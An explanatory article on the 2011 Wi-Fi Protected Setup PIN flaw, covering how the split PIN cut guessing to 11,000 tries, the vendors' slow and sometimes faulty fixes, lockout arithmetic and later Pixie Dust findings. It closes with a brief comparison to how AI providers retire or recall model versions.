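# How long flawed features stay in use after disclosure: the Wi-Fi Protected Setup PIN and what it suggests about AI companies

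## What was the WPS PIN flaw, and what were users told to do?

Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), which reached the market in 2007, lets a phone, printer or television join a home wireless network without anyone typing in the password. One of its methods uses an eight-digit code called the WPS PIN. The code belongs to the access point, the device (usually a home router) that provides the Wi-Fi network, and often appears on a sticker on the case. In December 2011 security researchers announced that a stranger within radio range could get the network's password after a few hours of automated guessing at the PIN. The official advice to owners was to turn WPS off. The public record of what happened next offers a comparison for how long AI companies take to withdraw a feature or a model version once they know that it is flawed.

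### Why WPS existed

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that certifies wireless products, created WPS because so many people were leaving their networks open. Encrypting a home network in 2006 meant finding the router's settings page, choosing among WEP, WPA and WPA2 (successive generations of Wi-Fi encryption, the first of them weak), and then repeating much of the work on every device. When it announced the program's name, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2006) cited a survey in which 43% of users had found installing security moderately to very difficult. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to make setup easier. The introduction to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup Specification* (2020) describes problems with support calls and returned equipment, and cites estimates that 60 to 70% of the people who got a wireless network running never configured its security.

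Several companies already had their own easy-setup systems. In an early review, *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) Need To Know*, Tim Higgins describes WPS as a merger of ideas from Broadcom, Buffalo, Atheros, Intel and Microsoft, which had been working at cross-purposes. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2007) certified the first products that January and promised that WPS would halve the number of setup steps. Glenn Fleishman, who ran the trade blog Wi-Fi Net News (2007), looked forward to never again picking out a password with arrow keys on a device without a keyboard. He also reported that WPS required WPA or WPA2 and, by design, did not support WEP. A household that used WPS properly therefore got modern encryption where it might otherwise have had none, so telling people to turn it off had a drawback.

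### The button and the PIN

WPS offers two main ways to join a network. In the push-button method, the owner presses a button on the access point and another, physical or on-screen, on the new device. The access point then admits new devices for only two minutes. The Wi-Fi Alliance warns in *How does Wi-Fi Protected Setup work?* that someone else in range could join during that time.

The PIN method has two forms. The owner can enter the new device's code on the access point's settings page, or enter the code from the access point's sticker on the new device. The flaw was in the second form. Stefan Viehböck's *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* (2011) compared what each method requires as proof that a person is entitled to join. Pushing the button requires physical access to the access point, and entering the new device's code requires access to the settings page. Entering the access point's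 code requires only the code, which makes this method a natural target for someone willing to try every possibility.

In several comments under journalist Brian Krebs's report on Krebs on Security (2011), one reader insisted that a stranger would first have to press the button on the router. Viehböck replied that the button was for the other connection method, and that an attacker only needed to be in range.

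Careful buyers also had almost no way to avoid the PIN. The alliance required it in all WPS devices, while the button was optional in some. WPS was on by default in every device Viehböck had access to. Krebs on Security stressed that an access point with WPS built in was exposed even if its owner had never used the feature.

### From 100 million guesses to 11,000

An eight-digit PIN has 100 million possible combinations. At the 1.3 seconds per guess that Viehböck assumed, trying them all would take about four years. Two design decisions cut that to a few hours.

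The more damaging one was that the access point confirms each half of the PIN separately. Someone guessing can therefore settle the first four digits, which takes at most 10,000 tries, and only then start on the last four, which takes at most another 10,000. The two numbers add where they ought to multiply, and 100 million becomes 20,000. The other decision concerned the eighth digit. It is a checksum, a digit that follows from the other seven by a fixed rule, so nobody has to guess it. That leaves three unknown digits in the second half, or 1,000 possibilities:

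10⁴ + 10³ = 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

The same figure appears in the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the note that made the flaw public. Working out the cases separately shows how much each design decision weakened the PIN.

| Weakness present | Guesses needed at most | Longest search at 1.3 seconds a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100,000,000 | about 4 years |
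| Checksum only | 10,000,000 | about 5 months |
| Separate halves only | 20,000 | about 7 hours |
| Both | 11,000 | about 4 hours |

Splitting the PIN was the serious flaw, since the checksum alone would have been tolerable. It was also a known kind of mistake. Raul Siles (2011), in *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN Brute Force Vulnerability*, an advisory for the SANS security institute, compared it to an old Windows login scheme that had handled a fourteen-character password as two seven-character halves.

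Even 11,000 guesses would be impractical if the access point paused or blocked attempts after a few wrong ones. Many products had no such lockout, though the early evidence for this was thin. Viehböck's table covers four routers. The D-Link and TP-Link models had no lockout. The Netgear had one, but it was so short that an attack would still succeed in under a day on average. The Linksys stopped responding to WPS at some point, which he attributed to a bug. (eWeek's *Flaw Makes WiFi Network Security Vulnerable to Brute Force Attacks* says he tested products from eight makers, but his paper does not support that.) CERT wrote that many routers reportedly lacked any lockout.

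A maker that had left out the lockout could add it with new firmware, the software built into the device, but the split PIN was part of the specification that all makers followed. Siles expected this kind of fault to take longer to fix, since the industry would have to agree on a new version of WPS before anyone could build it.

A correct PIN gave the attacker the network's password, however long it was. Changing the password did not help either, according to Craig Heffner, a researcher at the Maryland consultancy Tactical Network Solutions, because anyone with the PIN could obtain the new one. CERT scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The harm was limited because the attacker had to be within radio range, which Siles put at a few hundred metres or, in some cases, kilometres, so nobody could attack large numbers of routers around the world from one place.

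### Five weeks, from private notice to government alert

The CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of security flaws and alerts the affected companies, notified D-Link, Linksys and Netgear on 5 December 2011. Its note gives no notification date for the other makers it lists as affected, including Belkin, Buffalo, TP-Link and ZyXEL. Disclosure, meaning the public announcement, came 22 days after the three makers were privately notified. On 27 December, CERT published the note and Viehböck announced his findings.

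Heffner had found the same weakness independently. On 28 December, one day after Viehböck's announcement, Heffner's firm released software that exploited it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home and business Wi-Fi networks are vulnerable*. Viehböck published his own program on 29 December. He told Krebs that no router maker appeared to have issued a firmware update. On 6 January 2012 the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issued a national alert, *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) Vulnerable to Brute-Force Attack*, which warned that most access points supporting WPS were affected.

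Networks were at risk before the flaw was disclosed. Heffner's firm wrote that it had been testing and using the technique for nearly a year, eWeek reported, so at least one private company could get into these networks through most of 2011 while their owners were unaware of the flaw. The alliance had been selling copies of the full specification since 2007, and Viehböck thought it "very unlikely that nobody noticed" how much easier the design made guessing. Counting from 27 December 2011 therefore understates how long people were exposed, but it is the right way to measure how long the response took, because from that day makers and owners could act on public information.

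### What owners were supposed to do

CERT wrote, "We are currently unaware of a practical solution to this problem." As a workaround, it advised owners to disable the PIN feature in the router's configuration menu, where it might be called external registrar, router PIN or Wi-Fi Protected Setup, depending on the maker. Ten days later, US-CERT told owners to check the maker's website for updated firmware and to disable WPS where possible. It added that on some access points WPS might keep running after the menu showed it as off.

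News reports that week passed on other suggestions. eWeek mentioned WPA2 encryption with a strong password and a filter that admits only listed devices, and The Register's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup easily unlocked by security flaw* (2011) also mentioned the filter. Neither does much against this flaw while the PIN remains active. An attacker who has the PIN can get the password, however strong it is, and Krebs told a reader who relied on filtering that it was "not a terribly difficult" layer to get around. Turning WPS off was the only immediate step an owner could take that dealt with the cause.

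The alliance had aimed WPS at users "who possess little understanding of traditional Wi-Fi configuration", yet these users were now told to go into their router's configuration menus and find a setting whose name varied by maker. Infosecurity Magazine thought this might well be beyond home users. Even on Krebs's security blog, one commenter nearly concluded that his router had no WPS before he found it under "Automatic Security Configuration". Another wrote that nobody would know the feature existed without reading the article. A reader of the SANS advisory asked whether keeping WPS was worth the risk, since it was so handy for setting up printers.

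Siles guessed that the problem would last months, or possibly years, and pointed to the slow retirement of WEP. The industry would first have to correct the design, and then every maker would have to release firmware. He expected people to take longer still to install the firmware or switch WPS off.

### Four dates for measuring a response

His forecast shows why "fixed" is too loose a word. A maker can have published a repair that hardly any owner has installed, and shops can go on selling the old version in the meantime. Four dates keep these things apart:

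1. Disclosure. For the WPS PIN this is 27 December 2011.
2. A working repair or off switch. This is the first day on which an owner who follows the advice is actually safe. It can differ from one router model to the next, and a switch that leaves the feature running does not count.
3. New units shipped with the feature off or gone. Until this date the makers are still adding to the number of exposed devices.
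4. The feature gone from most units in use.

Only the fourth date describes the installed base, meaning all the units in use at a given time. It is the hardest date to establish, because makers know when they released a firmware update but not necessarily who installed it. Remediation, meaning whatever ends the exposure in systems people are using, can come years after the second date. The delay depends a good deal on the update channel, meaning how a change reaches systems in use and who controls that process. Under the January 2012 advice, the maker had to write the firmware, and then the owner had to learn of it, find it and install it.

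AI systems vary just as much in who controls updates. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it or switch it off for everyone. Customers may still be using an old version, because providers also offer snapshots, which are fixed versions that customers can keep using after newer ones appear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page presents snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent, though under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations* the company decides when each one shuts down. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the publisher cannot recall the copies. In the *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to its own open-weight models or revoke access to them after release. Much like a router maker in January 2012, the publisher can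 release a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

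## Could owners actually turn the feature off?

Whether owners could turn WPS off depended on the router, and they often could not tell which kind they had. Some models had a setting that worked, some had no setting, and others kept accepting PIN guesses even when the menu showed WPS as off. In his paper, Viehböck advised users to deactivate WPS but added, "This may not always be possible." In the week of disclosure, Dark Reading's *Disable WPS in WiFi routers* warned that some routers lacked an off option and that turning WPS off had no effect on others.

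### Routers with a switch and routers without one

Netgear's switch was the most useful, if it worked as described. Higgins (2012), in *Waiting For The WPS Fix*, asked several manufacturers whether turning WPS off on their products really stopped the attack. Netgear replied that owners could tick a box named "Disable Router's PIN" in the advanced wireless settings. This turned off the one dangerous method, and owners could still use the push button to add a printer without typing a password. Netgear added that few other makers offered such a control. Michael Horowitz, in *Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, a guide he updated over several years, likewise found that routers generally do not let owners turn the methods on and off separately.

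Even attentive owners could confuse disabling the PIN with disabling WPS as a whole. In *disable wps wifi protected setup on your router if you can*, forum user neilt0 (2012) passed the advice on to fellow hobbyists that January. One of them ticked Netgear's box to disable the PIN, then read that the owner of a similar Netgear model could disable the PIN but not all of WPS, and replied, "Oh well." If the box worked, this owner had already done enough, because the flaw was in the PIN.

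Buffalo told Higgins that turning the feature off did disable it, although the company was still checking its own firmware. On Buffalo routers that ran DD-WRT, an alternative firmware, the PIN method was off by default, and if an owner enabled it, it turned off again after a few minutes. These are the makers' own accounts, and testers soon disputed Netgear's. Where the off setting worked, owners lost little by using it. Higgins pointed out that people really need WPS only when they first set up a network, because each device keeps the password it receives.

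Other owners had no easy way to turn WPS off, or no way at all. Cisco's UC320W, a communications unit for offices, came with WPS on and no way to disable it. Technicolor told the CERT Coordination Center that owners could disable WPS completely by typing a command, on products that had a command line. Few home users would have managed that. Higgins reported that on 27 January Cisco promised firmware to disable WPS on eight products from Linksys, its home-router division, which implies that their owners could not reliably do so before.

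### The Linksys that stayed on

In January 2012 Sean Gallagher of Ars Technica tested a Linksys WRT54G2. As Higgins recounts it, a freely available guessing program found the router's PIN in about six hours. Gallagher then disabled WPS, as the official advice recommended, but found that the router had not really shut it off. He tested only one router. Higgins treated the fault as a Linksys problem that other makers did not necessarily share, so he asked them about it.

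An off setting that doesn't work is worse than no off setting. The UC320W had none, but its owner could at least learn that the unit was exposed and replace it, or reduce the exposure by turning the wireless off at night. (Higgins suggested a lamp timer for routers without a built-in schedule.) The WRT54G2 had a setting that didn't work, and an owner who had followed the instructions had no reason to do anything more.

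### Cisco's table and its corrections

Cisco's business products are the best-documented case, because the company published a table of them and then had to correct it. The first version, dated 11 January 2012, is preserved in AusCERT's *Cisco Security Response* (2012), a copy that Australia's computer emergency team sent to its members the next day. Cisco listed 11 vulnerable products, and all except the RV120W router had WPS on by default. According to the table, owners could permanently disable WPS on every product except the UC320W. Repaired software for all 11 was still "To Be Released", so disabling WPS was the only remedy owners had at the time. Cisco left out its Linksys and Valet home routers and said that information on them would follow.

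Cisco also wrote that it had verified that products with a setting to turn WPS off "do indeed disable it" and were not vulnerable afterwards. Seven weeks later, in the fourth revision of the same document, Cisco (2012) gave different answers for three of the products.

| Product | Could owners disable WPS? 11 January | 29 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UC320W | No | Yes, by loading a separate file |
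| WAP4410N | Yes | No |
| WRP400 | Yes | No |
| The other eight | Yes | Yes |

The entry for the UC320W changed because Cisco released a file that turned WPS off on 27 January, a month after disclosure. For the WRP400, the revision history records only that Cisco "updated information" about it on 18 January. The entry for the WAP4410N, an access point for small businesses, changed on 29 February, when Cisco thanked Bill Sanderson for pointing out "this document error".

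In the Cisco support thread *WAP4410N cannot disable WPS?*, Sanderson reports that he turned WPS off in the access point's menu and again by typed command. The menu showed it as off, but two testing programs still listed the device as vulnerable, and one began guessing the PIN. A fault in his method is unlikely, because he had run the same check on at least three access points from two other makers, and the switch worked on those. He noted that the WAP4410N slowed the guessing enough that finding the PIN would take at least days. Troy Fridley, an incident manager on Cisco's security team, replied that the team responsible had confirmed the observations, which means that both the published table and the device's menu were wrong.

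Cisco could have found a warning on its own forum. In *Wifi Protected Setup (WPS)*, which appears to be an older thread, a customer named sean asked how to disable WPS on a WAP4410N and was told there was no such option. Results also seem to have varied with the firmware. One customer in Sanderson's thread got the typed command to work after an upgrade. Another, on the newest release, found that WPS stayed on even though the access point showed it as off. His organisation prohibited WPS, so he concluded that he could not use the product at all. In a post dated 13 April 2012 in Cisco Community's *About verbaetim*, a system administrator still could not turn WPS off.

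The February revision still included the sentence about having verified the switches. Cisco had the hardware, the source code and a security team, yet at least one of its ten "Yes" answers was wrong, and it learned of the mistake from a customer. A home user had much less chance of discovering such an error.

### What the testers found in February

Security researchers compared results on Full Disclosure, a public mailing list about security flaws, in a thread titled "Linksys Routers still Vulnerable to Wps vulnerability". On 12 February, Rob Fuller reported that he had tested six Linksys models and that all appeared to disable WPS completely. He assumed this was why Cisco was not putting much effort into a further fix, though Cisco had promised its Linksys firmware two weeks earlier. Dan Kaminsky (2012) replied by asking whether the routers had only stopped advertising WPS.

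Fuller wrote that WPS went off as soon as the owner changed any single wireless setting, whereas Gallagher had set WPS itself to off. On the WAP4410N the effect was apparently the reverse, since the customer who opened the Cisco thread found that WPS came on when he changed the default network name. Two people who both tested "a Cisco router with WPS off" could therefore be describing different things.

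The next day, on the same list, Chris Nelson (2012) reported that the WPS setting made no difference on a Netgear and a Linksys router. He had recovered the network password from both in about four hours. He did not have the model numbers with him, and he said in a follow-up that he had run the tests in early to mid January and would check them again. Kaminsky called the finding fairly significant and asked for confirmation. Ian Hayes (2012) replied that the Netgear N750 definitely remained vulnerable with WPS disabled. Belkin routers appeared not to, since his testing program hung with WPS off and ran immediately when he turned it back on.

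Netgear had said that its PIN box eliminated the attack. Neither Nelson nor Hayes specified which Netgear setting he had used, so their reports do not conclusively refute that claim. They do give reason to doubt that it was true of every model.

Informal tests like these are much better at proving that a switch fails than that it works. If someone recovers the password from a router with WPS off, the switch does not work on that unit with that firmware. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since the program may have stalled because of a poor signal, a lockout or a crash. Hayes's Belkin test is the most convincing of the failed attempts because he turned WPS back on and saw the attack resume, which rules out most of those explanations. The tests cannot show what share of routers had a switch that did not work, because the testers used whatever routers they owned. Most of the tests also cannot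 be repeated, because the testers did not give model and firmware numbers.

The same doubt applied to the public spreadsheet of test results that US-CERT had directed owners to. It had a column for whether WPS could be disabled and stayed off. Derek Grocke (2012), also on Full Disclosure, wondered whether everyone who filled it in had retested the router after turning WPS off. Someone who only saw the menu change could have entered "yes" in good faith.

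### Silent but still answering

Kaminsky's question to Fuller was a good one because announcing WPS and accepting a PIN are separate functions. An access point constantly broadcasts short announcements that carry the network's name and a list of features, including WPS. A maker could therefore build an off switch that removed WPS from the announcements but still let the access point accept a PIN. William Warren (2012) told the list that many Cisco devices did this, but he referred readers to a podcast and reported no test of his own. Kaminsky asked whether he had directly confirmed it, adding that it would be "a quick and dirty way" to turn the feature off. Nelson promised to look at the announcements from his routers. His January result fits Warren's claim, but it would fit equally well with a switch that did nothing.

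If such routers existed, they would have defeated the check that Higgins recommended to owners. He told them to delete the saved network from a computer and join it again. If the computer asked only for the password, WPS was off, but if it offered automatic setup, a PIN or a button, WPS was still on. A computer makes that offer because the router advertises WPS, so a router that stopped advertising WPS but still accepted PINs would pass the check and remain open to anyone who tried one.

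Anyone who counts exposed routers by listening to these announcements, as later field surveys did, would make the same mistake and record the router as safe. They can also make the opposite mistake because, as Horowitz points out, scanning apps show whether WPS is on but not which of its methods is active. A Netgear router with its PIN disabled and its button working would look just as exposed as one with both enabled. A scan can show that a router's menu is wrong, as on the WAP4410N, but not whether the PIN works.

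### What an opt-out asks of the owner

The advice to turn off WPS protected owners only if they heard of the flaw, their router had a setting to disable the feature, they found that setting, and it worked. If any of these conditions failed, the network stayed exposed. Owners also needed a way to check the setting, because one that did nothing could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

Owners first had to hear about the flaw, which was a serious obstacle. Siles called for a worldwide awareness campaign under the slogan "Disable WPS!!" and promised articles for ordinary users in January. Owners who did hear about it then had to find a setting whose name varied by manufacturer.

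For a decade after disclosure, owners could not count on having a setting to turn WPS off. Nearly a year after disclosure, Raavian Rehman complained in *Cisco/Linksys Router Vulnerabilities* that he still could not disable WPS on his Linksys E3000 and that Cisco's shop was selling refurbished units of the same model. An update could also remove the setting. In January 2016 Rainer (2016), who ran two Cisco WAP321 access points, found that the newer firmware had no WPS page, although WPS was still on in one of them. Another customer's workaround was to go back to the older firmware, turn WPS off there, and upgrade again. Horowitz found no way to disable WPS on a Netgear R7500 v2 in January 2019, and in February 2022 drcos (2022) reported the same in *WAX202* of a Netgear access point sold to businesses. By then, a device without the setting was not necessarily vulnerable to PIN guessing. An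 experienced user who answered drcos thought that makers had long since dealt with that problem, and worried more about strangers pressing the WPS button.

Checking whether WPS was off was no easier. In December 2017 Horowitz scanned a Ubiquiti AmpliFi home network, and the scan showed WPS as on although the app showed it as off. The company's support staff blamed the add-on units that extend the signal, but this network had none. They had earlier told him that AmpliFi supported only the push-button method, which would make the PIN flaw irrelevant, but he had no way to confirm that.

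Losses at each step add up quickly. If four-fifths of the remaining owners got past each step, about 41% (0.8⁴) would be protected after the first four, and after the fifth, about 33% (0.8⁵) would also know they were protected. The real shares are unknown, and the share who got past the first step was probably far below four-fifths.

A safe default spares the owner nearly all of this. Netgear told Higgins in January 2012 that it was considering shipping routers with the PIN disabled. Grocke had set up an isolated test device with a tempting network name and recorded attack traffic within two days, and suggested that the PIN should turn itself off an hour after an owner activated it. Either change would have protected people who never heard of the flaw. But routers already in homes could get it only through new firmware, which the makers had not yet written.

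## How long did router makers take to ship a fix?

Router makers had a written warning about PIN guessing long before December 2011. Jouni Malinen maintains hostapd, an open-source program that makes a computer or router work as an access point. In *Hands-on*, a January 2012 reply on a developers' mailing list, he pointed out that version 1.0h of the WPS specification already described the risk and a way to reduce it. "Unfortunately, some WPS implementations do not follow that guidance," he wrote.

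### The warning in the specification

In version 1.0h of the specification, the Wi-Fi Alliance warned that people were very likely to reuse a PIN printed on a label, which left it open to attack. It said that an access point with such a PIN "should" count failed attempts and then lock, refusing further setup by PIN. In a specification, "should" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, and the alliance used "must" only for how an access point behaves once it has locked. A maker could therefore allow any number of wrong PINs, or omit the lockout entirely, and still claim to follow the specification.

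The alliance also overestimated the PIN's strength, putting it at about 23 bits, or ten million combinations. Guessing the PIN actually takes 11,000 tries, which corresponds to about 13 bits. Makers who read the passage knew that guessing was possible, but not that it would be about 900 times faster than the stated strength implied. Viehböck told KrebsOnSecurity that the alliance's members "were clearly opting for usability". The text of version 1.0h fits a milder criticism, that the alliance saw the danger and trusted each maker to handle it.

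Malinen's project, hostapd, added a lockout in early 2009, almost three years before disclosure. After four wrong PINs the program locks setup, and it normally writes the lock into its settings file so that a restart does not clear it. The code change, *WPS: Lock AP Setup on multiple AP PIN validation failures*, added 98 lines. Malinen thought it safer still to have no fixed PIN, and hostapd does not let devices join with the router's PIN unless someone deliberately sets one.

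So a small, working lockout was public well before most owners had heard of the problem. A maker with its own WPS code could not simply paste in those 98 lines and would have had to test the result on every model, but it did not have to invent a fix.

Certification did not ensure a lockout either. The D-Link router that Viehböck tested was WPS-certified and had none. But Cisco, in a statement that Higgins quotes, wrote that the WPS 1.0 standard requires a 60-second lockout after three failed attempts. The passage on lockouts in version 1.0h does not give those numbers, and a certified router with no lockout is hard to reconcile with Cisco's claim.

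### January 2012: waiting for the alliance

D-Link, Linksys and Netgear had 22 days' private notice, but none of them appears to have had new firmware ready on the day of disclosure. When Higgins asked manufacturers for their plans, several pointed to the Wi-Fi Alliance. D-Link replied through its public relations firm that it was working with the alliance and should have an update the following week. Higgins kept revising his article until 27 January but never added an update from D-Link. Cisco wrote on 11 January that it was working on methods the alliance had recommended for routers already in use. ZyXEL looked forward to "the creation and implementation of security improvements", which Higgins found strange from a manufacturer, as though it were waiting for someone else to solve the problem.

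TRENDnet, which CERT had not listed, was more forthcoming. It confirmed that its products were affected and said it was "scrambling". It wanted to remove the PIN and keep the push button, but was not sure this was feasible.

Netgear expected the "upcoming WPS 2.0 standard" to deal with the flaw, but a router that followed version 2.0 as it stood when Netgear wrote could still have been vulnerable. The Wi-Fi Alliance had published version 2.0.0 of the specification in December 2010 and revised it in August 2011. According to the Alliance's version history, strong protection against guessing became mandatory only in the next revision, on 30 January 2012.

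Router makers could reasonably wait a few weeks for the alliance's new rule, because they might have had to replace any lockout they designed before it came out. After 30 January, that was a weak reason to delay.

Public information was still scarce. When the CERT Coordination Center last revised its note, on 10 May 2012, only one of the nine makers it listed as affected, Technicolor, had sent it information to publish. CERT linked to further information from Cisco and its Linksys division, and knew of none from the other six. This doesn't prove that those six did nothing, since Netgear had given Higgins a link to its own support page in January and CERT's entry for Netgear still recorded no further information. But owners who checked the note would usually not have learned whether a fix existed.

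### Linksys's list

Linksys published a list of 44 affected model versions, which the pseudonymous farthvader (2012) copied to the Full Disclosure mailing list on 10 February in *Linksys Routers still Vulnerable to Wps vulnerability*. Nine had an expected date for a fix, seven in early March and two in mid-March. The other 35 were marked "To Be Disclosed", which farthvader took to mean that Linksys had no idea when they would be fixed.

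The nine were the products for which Cisco had promised firmware in January, with two versions of one router counted separately. Eight belonged to Linksys's E series and the ninth was a range extender. None of the 16 versions in the older WRT line had a date for a fix. They included the WRT54G2, on which turning WPS off had not worked in Ars Technica's test, and the WRT320N, one of the four routers in Viehböck's paper. Linksys was evidently starting with its newer products, which would protect future buyers sooner than existing owners.

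Farthvader argued that the work should have taken two weeks at most, even with testing and legal review. He suspected that Cisco had outsourced some Linksys firmware and did not always have the source code, but he called his evidence circumstantial and did not present it. But someone who replied to him on Full Disclosure thought that, apart from slowing down the guesses, "there isn't much of a fix".

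One file gives some support to the view that writing the code took less time than testing and releasing it. Softpedia's *Cisco Linksys E4200 Router Firmware 1004 Build 11* describes an update that added both an off switch and a lockout, and the file name contains the date 16 January 2012. Linksys's list gave early March as the date of the fix for the first version of the E4200. If the date in the file name is the day Linksys built the file, the company had working code 20 days after disclosure and then took six or seven more weeks to test and release it. A date in a file name is weak evidence, though, and Linksys may have released the file before it updated its list.

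Cisco had updated four Linksys models by early March and had updates for a few more on the way, according to The Verge's *Wi-Fi Alliance responds to WPS security flaw, many still vulnerable to attack*. Some owners then needed a second update. Linksys' *Firmware Release History* (2013) for the second version of the E1200 lists one release that adds a setting to turn WPS off, followed by another that adds a lockout. Owners who installed only the first were still exposed unless they turned WPS off. Linksys did not date the individual releases, so the lockout could have arrived at any point up to August 2013.

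Nearly a year after disclosure, most models on Linksys's list still had no fix, according to Rehman, who owned one of them, an E3000. His only remaining option was to replace Linksys's firmware with an alternative such as DD-WRT, a difficult task for many people who buy a router with a setup button. Rehman was an angry customer and gave no count. But the list had marked the E3000 "To Be Disclosed" in February, and four-fifths of its entries initially had no date, which is consistent with his description.

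### Cisco's business products

Cisco's small-business customers also waited for a fix. The last revision of Cisco's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup PIN Brute Force Vulnerability* (2012), dated 29 February, listed repaired software for ten of the eleven affected products as "To Be Released". The fix for the eleventh, the WRP400, was expected in February 2012, which ended that day. Cisco also listed ten groups of cable and DSL products as "Under Investigation", meaning that two months after disclosure it had not yet determined whether they were vulnerable.

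The fix for the RV110W, a small office router, has a firm date. Cisco (2012) announced it in release notes of 19 March, 83 days after disclosure. After ten wrong attempts in a row, the router would now turn off its PIN for 24 hours, or until someone restarted the router or turned the PIN back on. The same update turned the push-button method off by default, although the flaw was in the PIN.

Another part of the company seems to have overlooked the warning. In September 2012, nine months after disclosure, Cisco (2012) published release notes for the RV120W, which it had listed as vulnerable in January. The WPS push button did not work properly on this router, so Cisco suggested setting up WPS "using the PIN method". It may have meant the safe form, in which the owner enters a new device's code on the router's settings page, but it did not specify. None of the changes listed for that release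 concerned PIN guessing, though an earlier release may have dealt with it.

For the models with a date, the wait was roughly ten to twelve weeks. This is not an industry average, because some makers, including D-Link, Belkin and TP-Link, gave CERT no dates, and the typical model on Linksys's February list had none.

### A new rule for new products

The alliance acted faster than most of its members, publishing its revised specification on 30 January 2012, 34 days after disclosure. The earlier "should" became a requirement with a numerical limit. In the current text, an access point with a fixed PIN must lock after at most ten consecutive failures and stay locked until the owner unlocks it, for example through the settings page or by restarting the router. Failures count no matter how far apart they are or how many devices they come from, so an attacker can't avoid the lock by waiting or by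 pretending to be several devices. Makers can add shorter pauses but must still include the lock. While the router is locked, the owner can still add devices by other WPS methods.

The alliance agreed on a new version of WPS quickly because it left the design fault in place. Siles had expected this step to be the slow one. The 2020 version of the specification still has a section on splitting the PIN and still requires a PIN on every WPS device. Changing how the two sides check the PIN would probably have required new software for every printer and laptop that used it, as well as for the routers. A lockout requires a change only in the router, so the devices people already owned would keep working.

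In early March the alliance said in a statement, printed by The Verge, that it had "quickly updated its test plan and certification program" so that all certified WPS devices would resist guessing. The Verge complained that the alliance did not explain how, and that it offered nothing for older routers. The revised specification answers the first complaint. The second was fair, and it follows from how certification works. The alliance tests products that makers submit, and makers can put the certification logo on the box if the product passes. A new test changes what makers have to build to get the logo. It does not change routers that passed the old test and are already in use, because the alliance does not write their firmware and has no way to update it.

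Missing Remote's *Wi-Fi Alliance Finally Responds to WPS Vulnerability* pointed out that people who had already bought a router still had to wait for its manufacturer or try to turn WPS off. The new test also did not apply to products that had WPS but no certification. Viehböck had named TP-Link as a maker of such products.

### Why makers chose a lockout

Removing the PIN would have ended the problem. Netgear's tick box, if it worked as described, shows that WPS could work with the push button alone. But certification required the PIN, so a maker that removed it would have lost the right to sell the product as WPS-certified. Technicolor told CERT that it would follow the alliance's recommendation, a lock after ten wrong PINs, to keep its devices certified.

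A lockout also looked good enough on paper. Viehböck had published a table of how long a full search would take under different lockouts. At 1.3 seconds a guess, 11,000 guesses take 14,300 seconds, or 3.97 hours. A lockout adds one pause each time the attacker uses up the permitted number of attempts:

longest search = guessing time + (number of pauses × length of each pause)

If a router pauses for one minute after every three wrong PINs, 11,000 guesses involve about 3,667 pauses, or 61.1 hours of waiting. Adding the 3.97 hours of guessing brings the total to about 65 hours. If the router instead pauses for an hour after every five wrong PINs, there are 2,200 pauses and the search takes nearly 92 days. The last row of the table repeats this calculation for the rule Cisco gave the RV110W.

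| Lockout | Pauses in a full search | Longest search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 4 hours |
| 1 minute after 3 wrong PINs | 3,667 | 65 hours |
| 1 hour after 15 | 733 | 31 days |
| 1 hour after 10 | 1,100 | 46 days |
| 1 hour after 5 | 2,200 | 92 days |
| 24 hours after 10 (RV110W) | 1,100 | about 3 years |

On average, a search succeeds in half the time shown. The guessing itself takes at most four hours, so nearly all the protection comes from the pauses. With a one-minute pause, the full search takes 65 hours, which is still practical for an attacker living next door. Cisco, whose business products already had that pause, therefore told customers that it did not substantially help and that they should turn WPS off.

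Technicolor's existing products paused for five minutes after five wrong attempts. The company reported a penetration test result of 189.44 hours, nearly eight days, for a full search. The formula gives exactly that figure if each guess takes two seconds, so Technicolor probably calculated the total from a measured guessing speed. A patient neighbour could still complete an eight-day search, and Viehböck pointed out that even the longer searches in his table are feasible because an access point typically runs for months.

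The alliance's permanent lock is much stronger than any of these pauses. Ten guesses cover a thousandth of the 10,000 possible first halves, and then the attacker has to wait for the owner to release the lock. Its weakness is that restarting the router releases it. A household that restarts its router once a week would give a stranger ten more guesses each time, and at that rate a full search would take about 21 years. The RV110W's rule fell short of the new requirement because it released the lock after a day, but a three-year search was still a great improvement on a four-hour one.

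All of this assumes that an attacker has to try PINs on the access point one at a time. A lockout counts wrong guesses, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can work out the PIN without making them.

### Pixie Dust and the 2025 study

In 2014 a researcher disclosed a second WPS flaw, known as Pixie Dust, which lets someone within range of a router that generates poor random numbers work out its PIN from a single exchange. Routers that kept the PIN and added a lockout could still be vulnerable, while any whose makers had removed the PIN in 2012 would have been immune. Keeping the PIN preserved certification, but it left owners dependent on another firmware update.

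In 2025 NetRise, a firmware security company, found 24 routers, range extenders and access points from six makers with firmware that was vulnerable to Pixie Dust when it was released. Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed* quotes the main results. The makers had patched four of the 24, on average 9.6 years after the flaw became public. Another 13 were still officially supported but had no patch, and the remaining seven had reached the end of their support without one.

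Craig Heffner of NetRise, who independently found the original PIN flaw in 2011, told IT Brew that the study began after a hobbyist emailed him. Heffner had assumed that makers had dealt with Pixie Dust long ago, but the hobbyist had tried the attack on eleven routers and it had worked on five.

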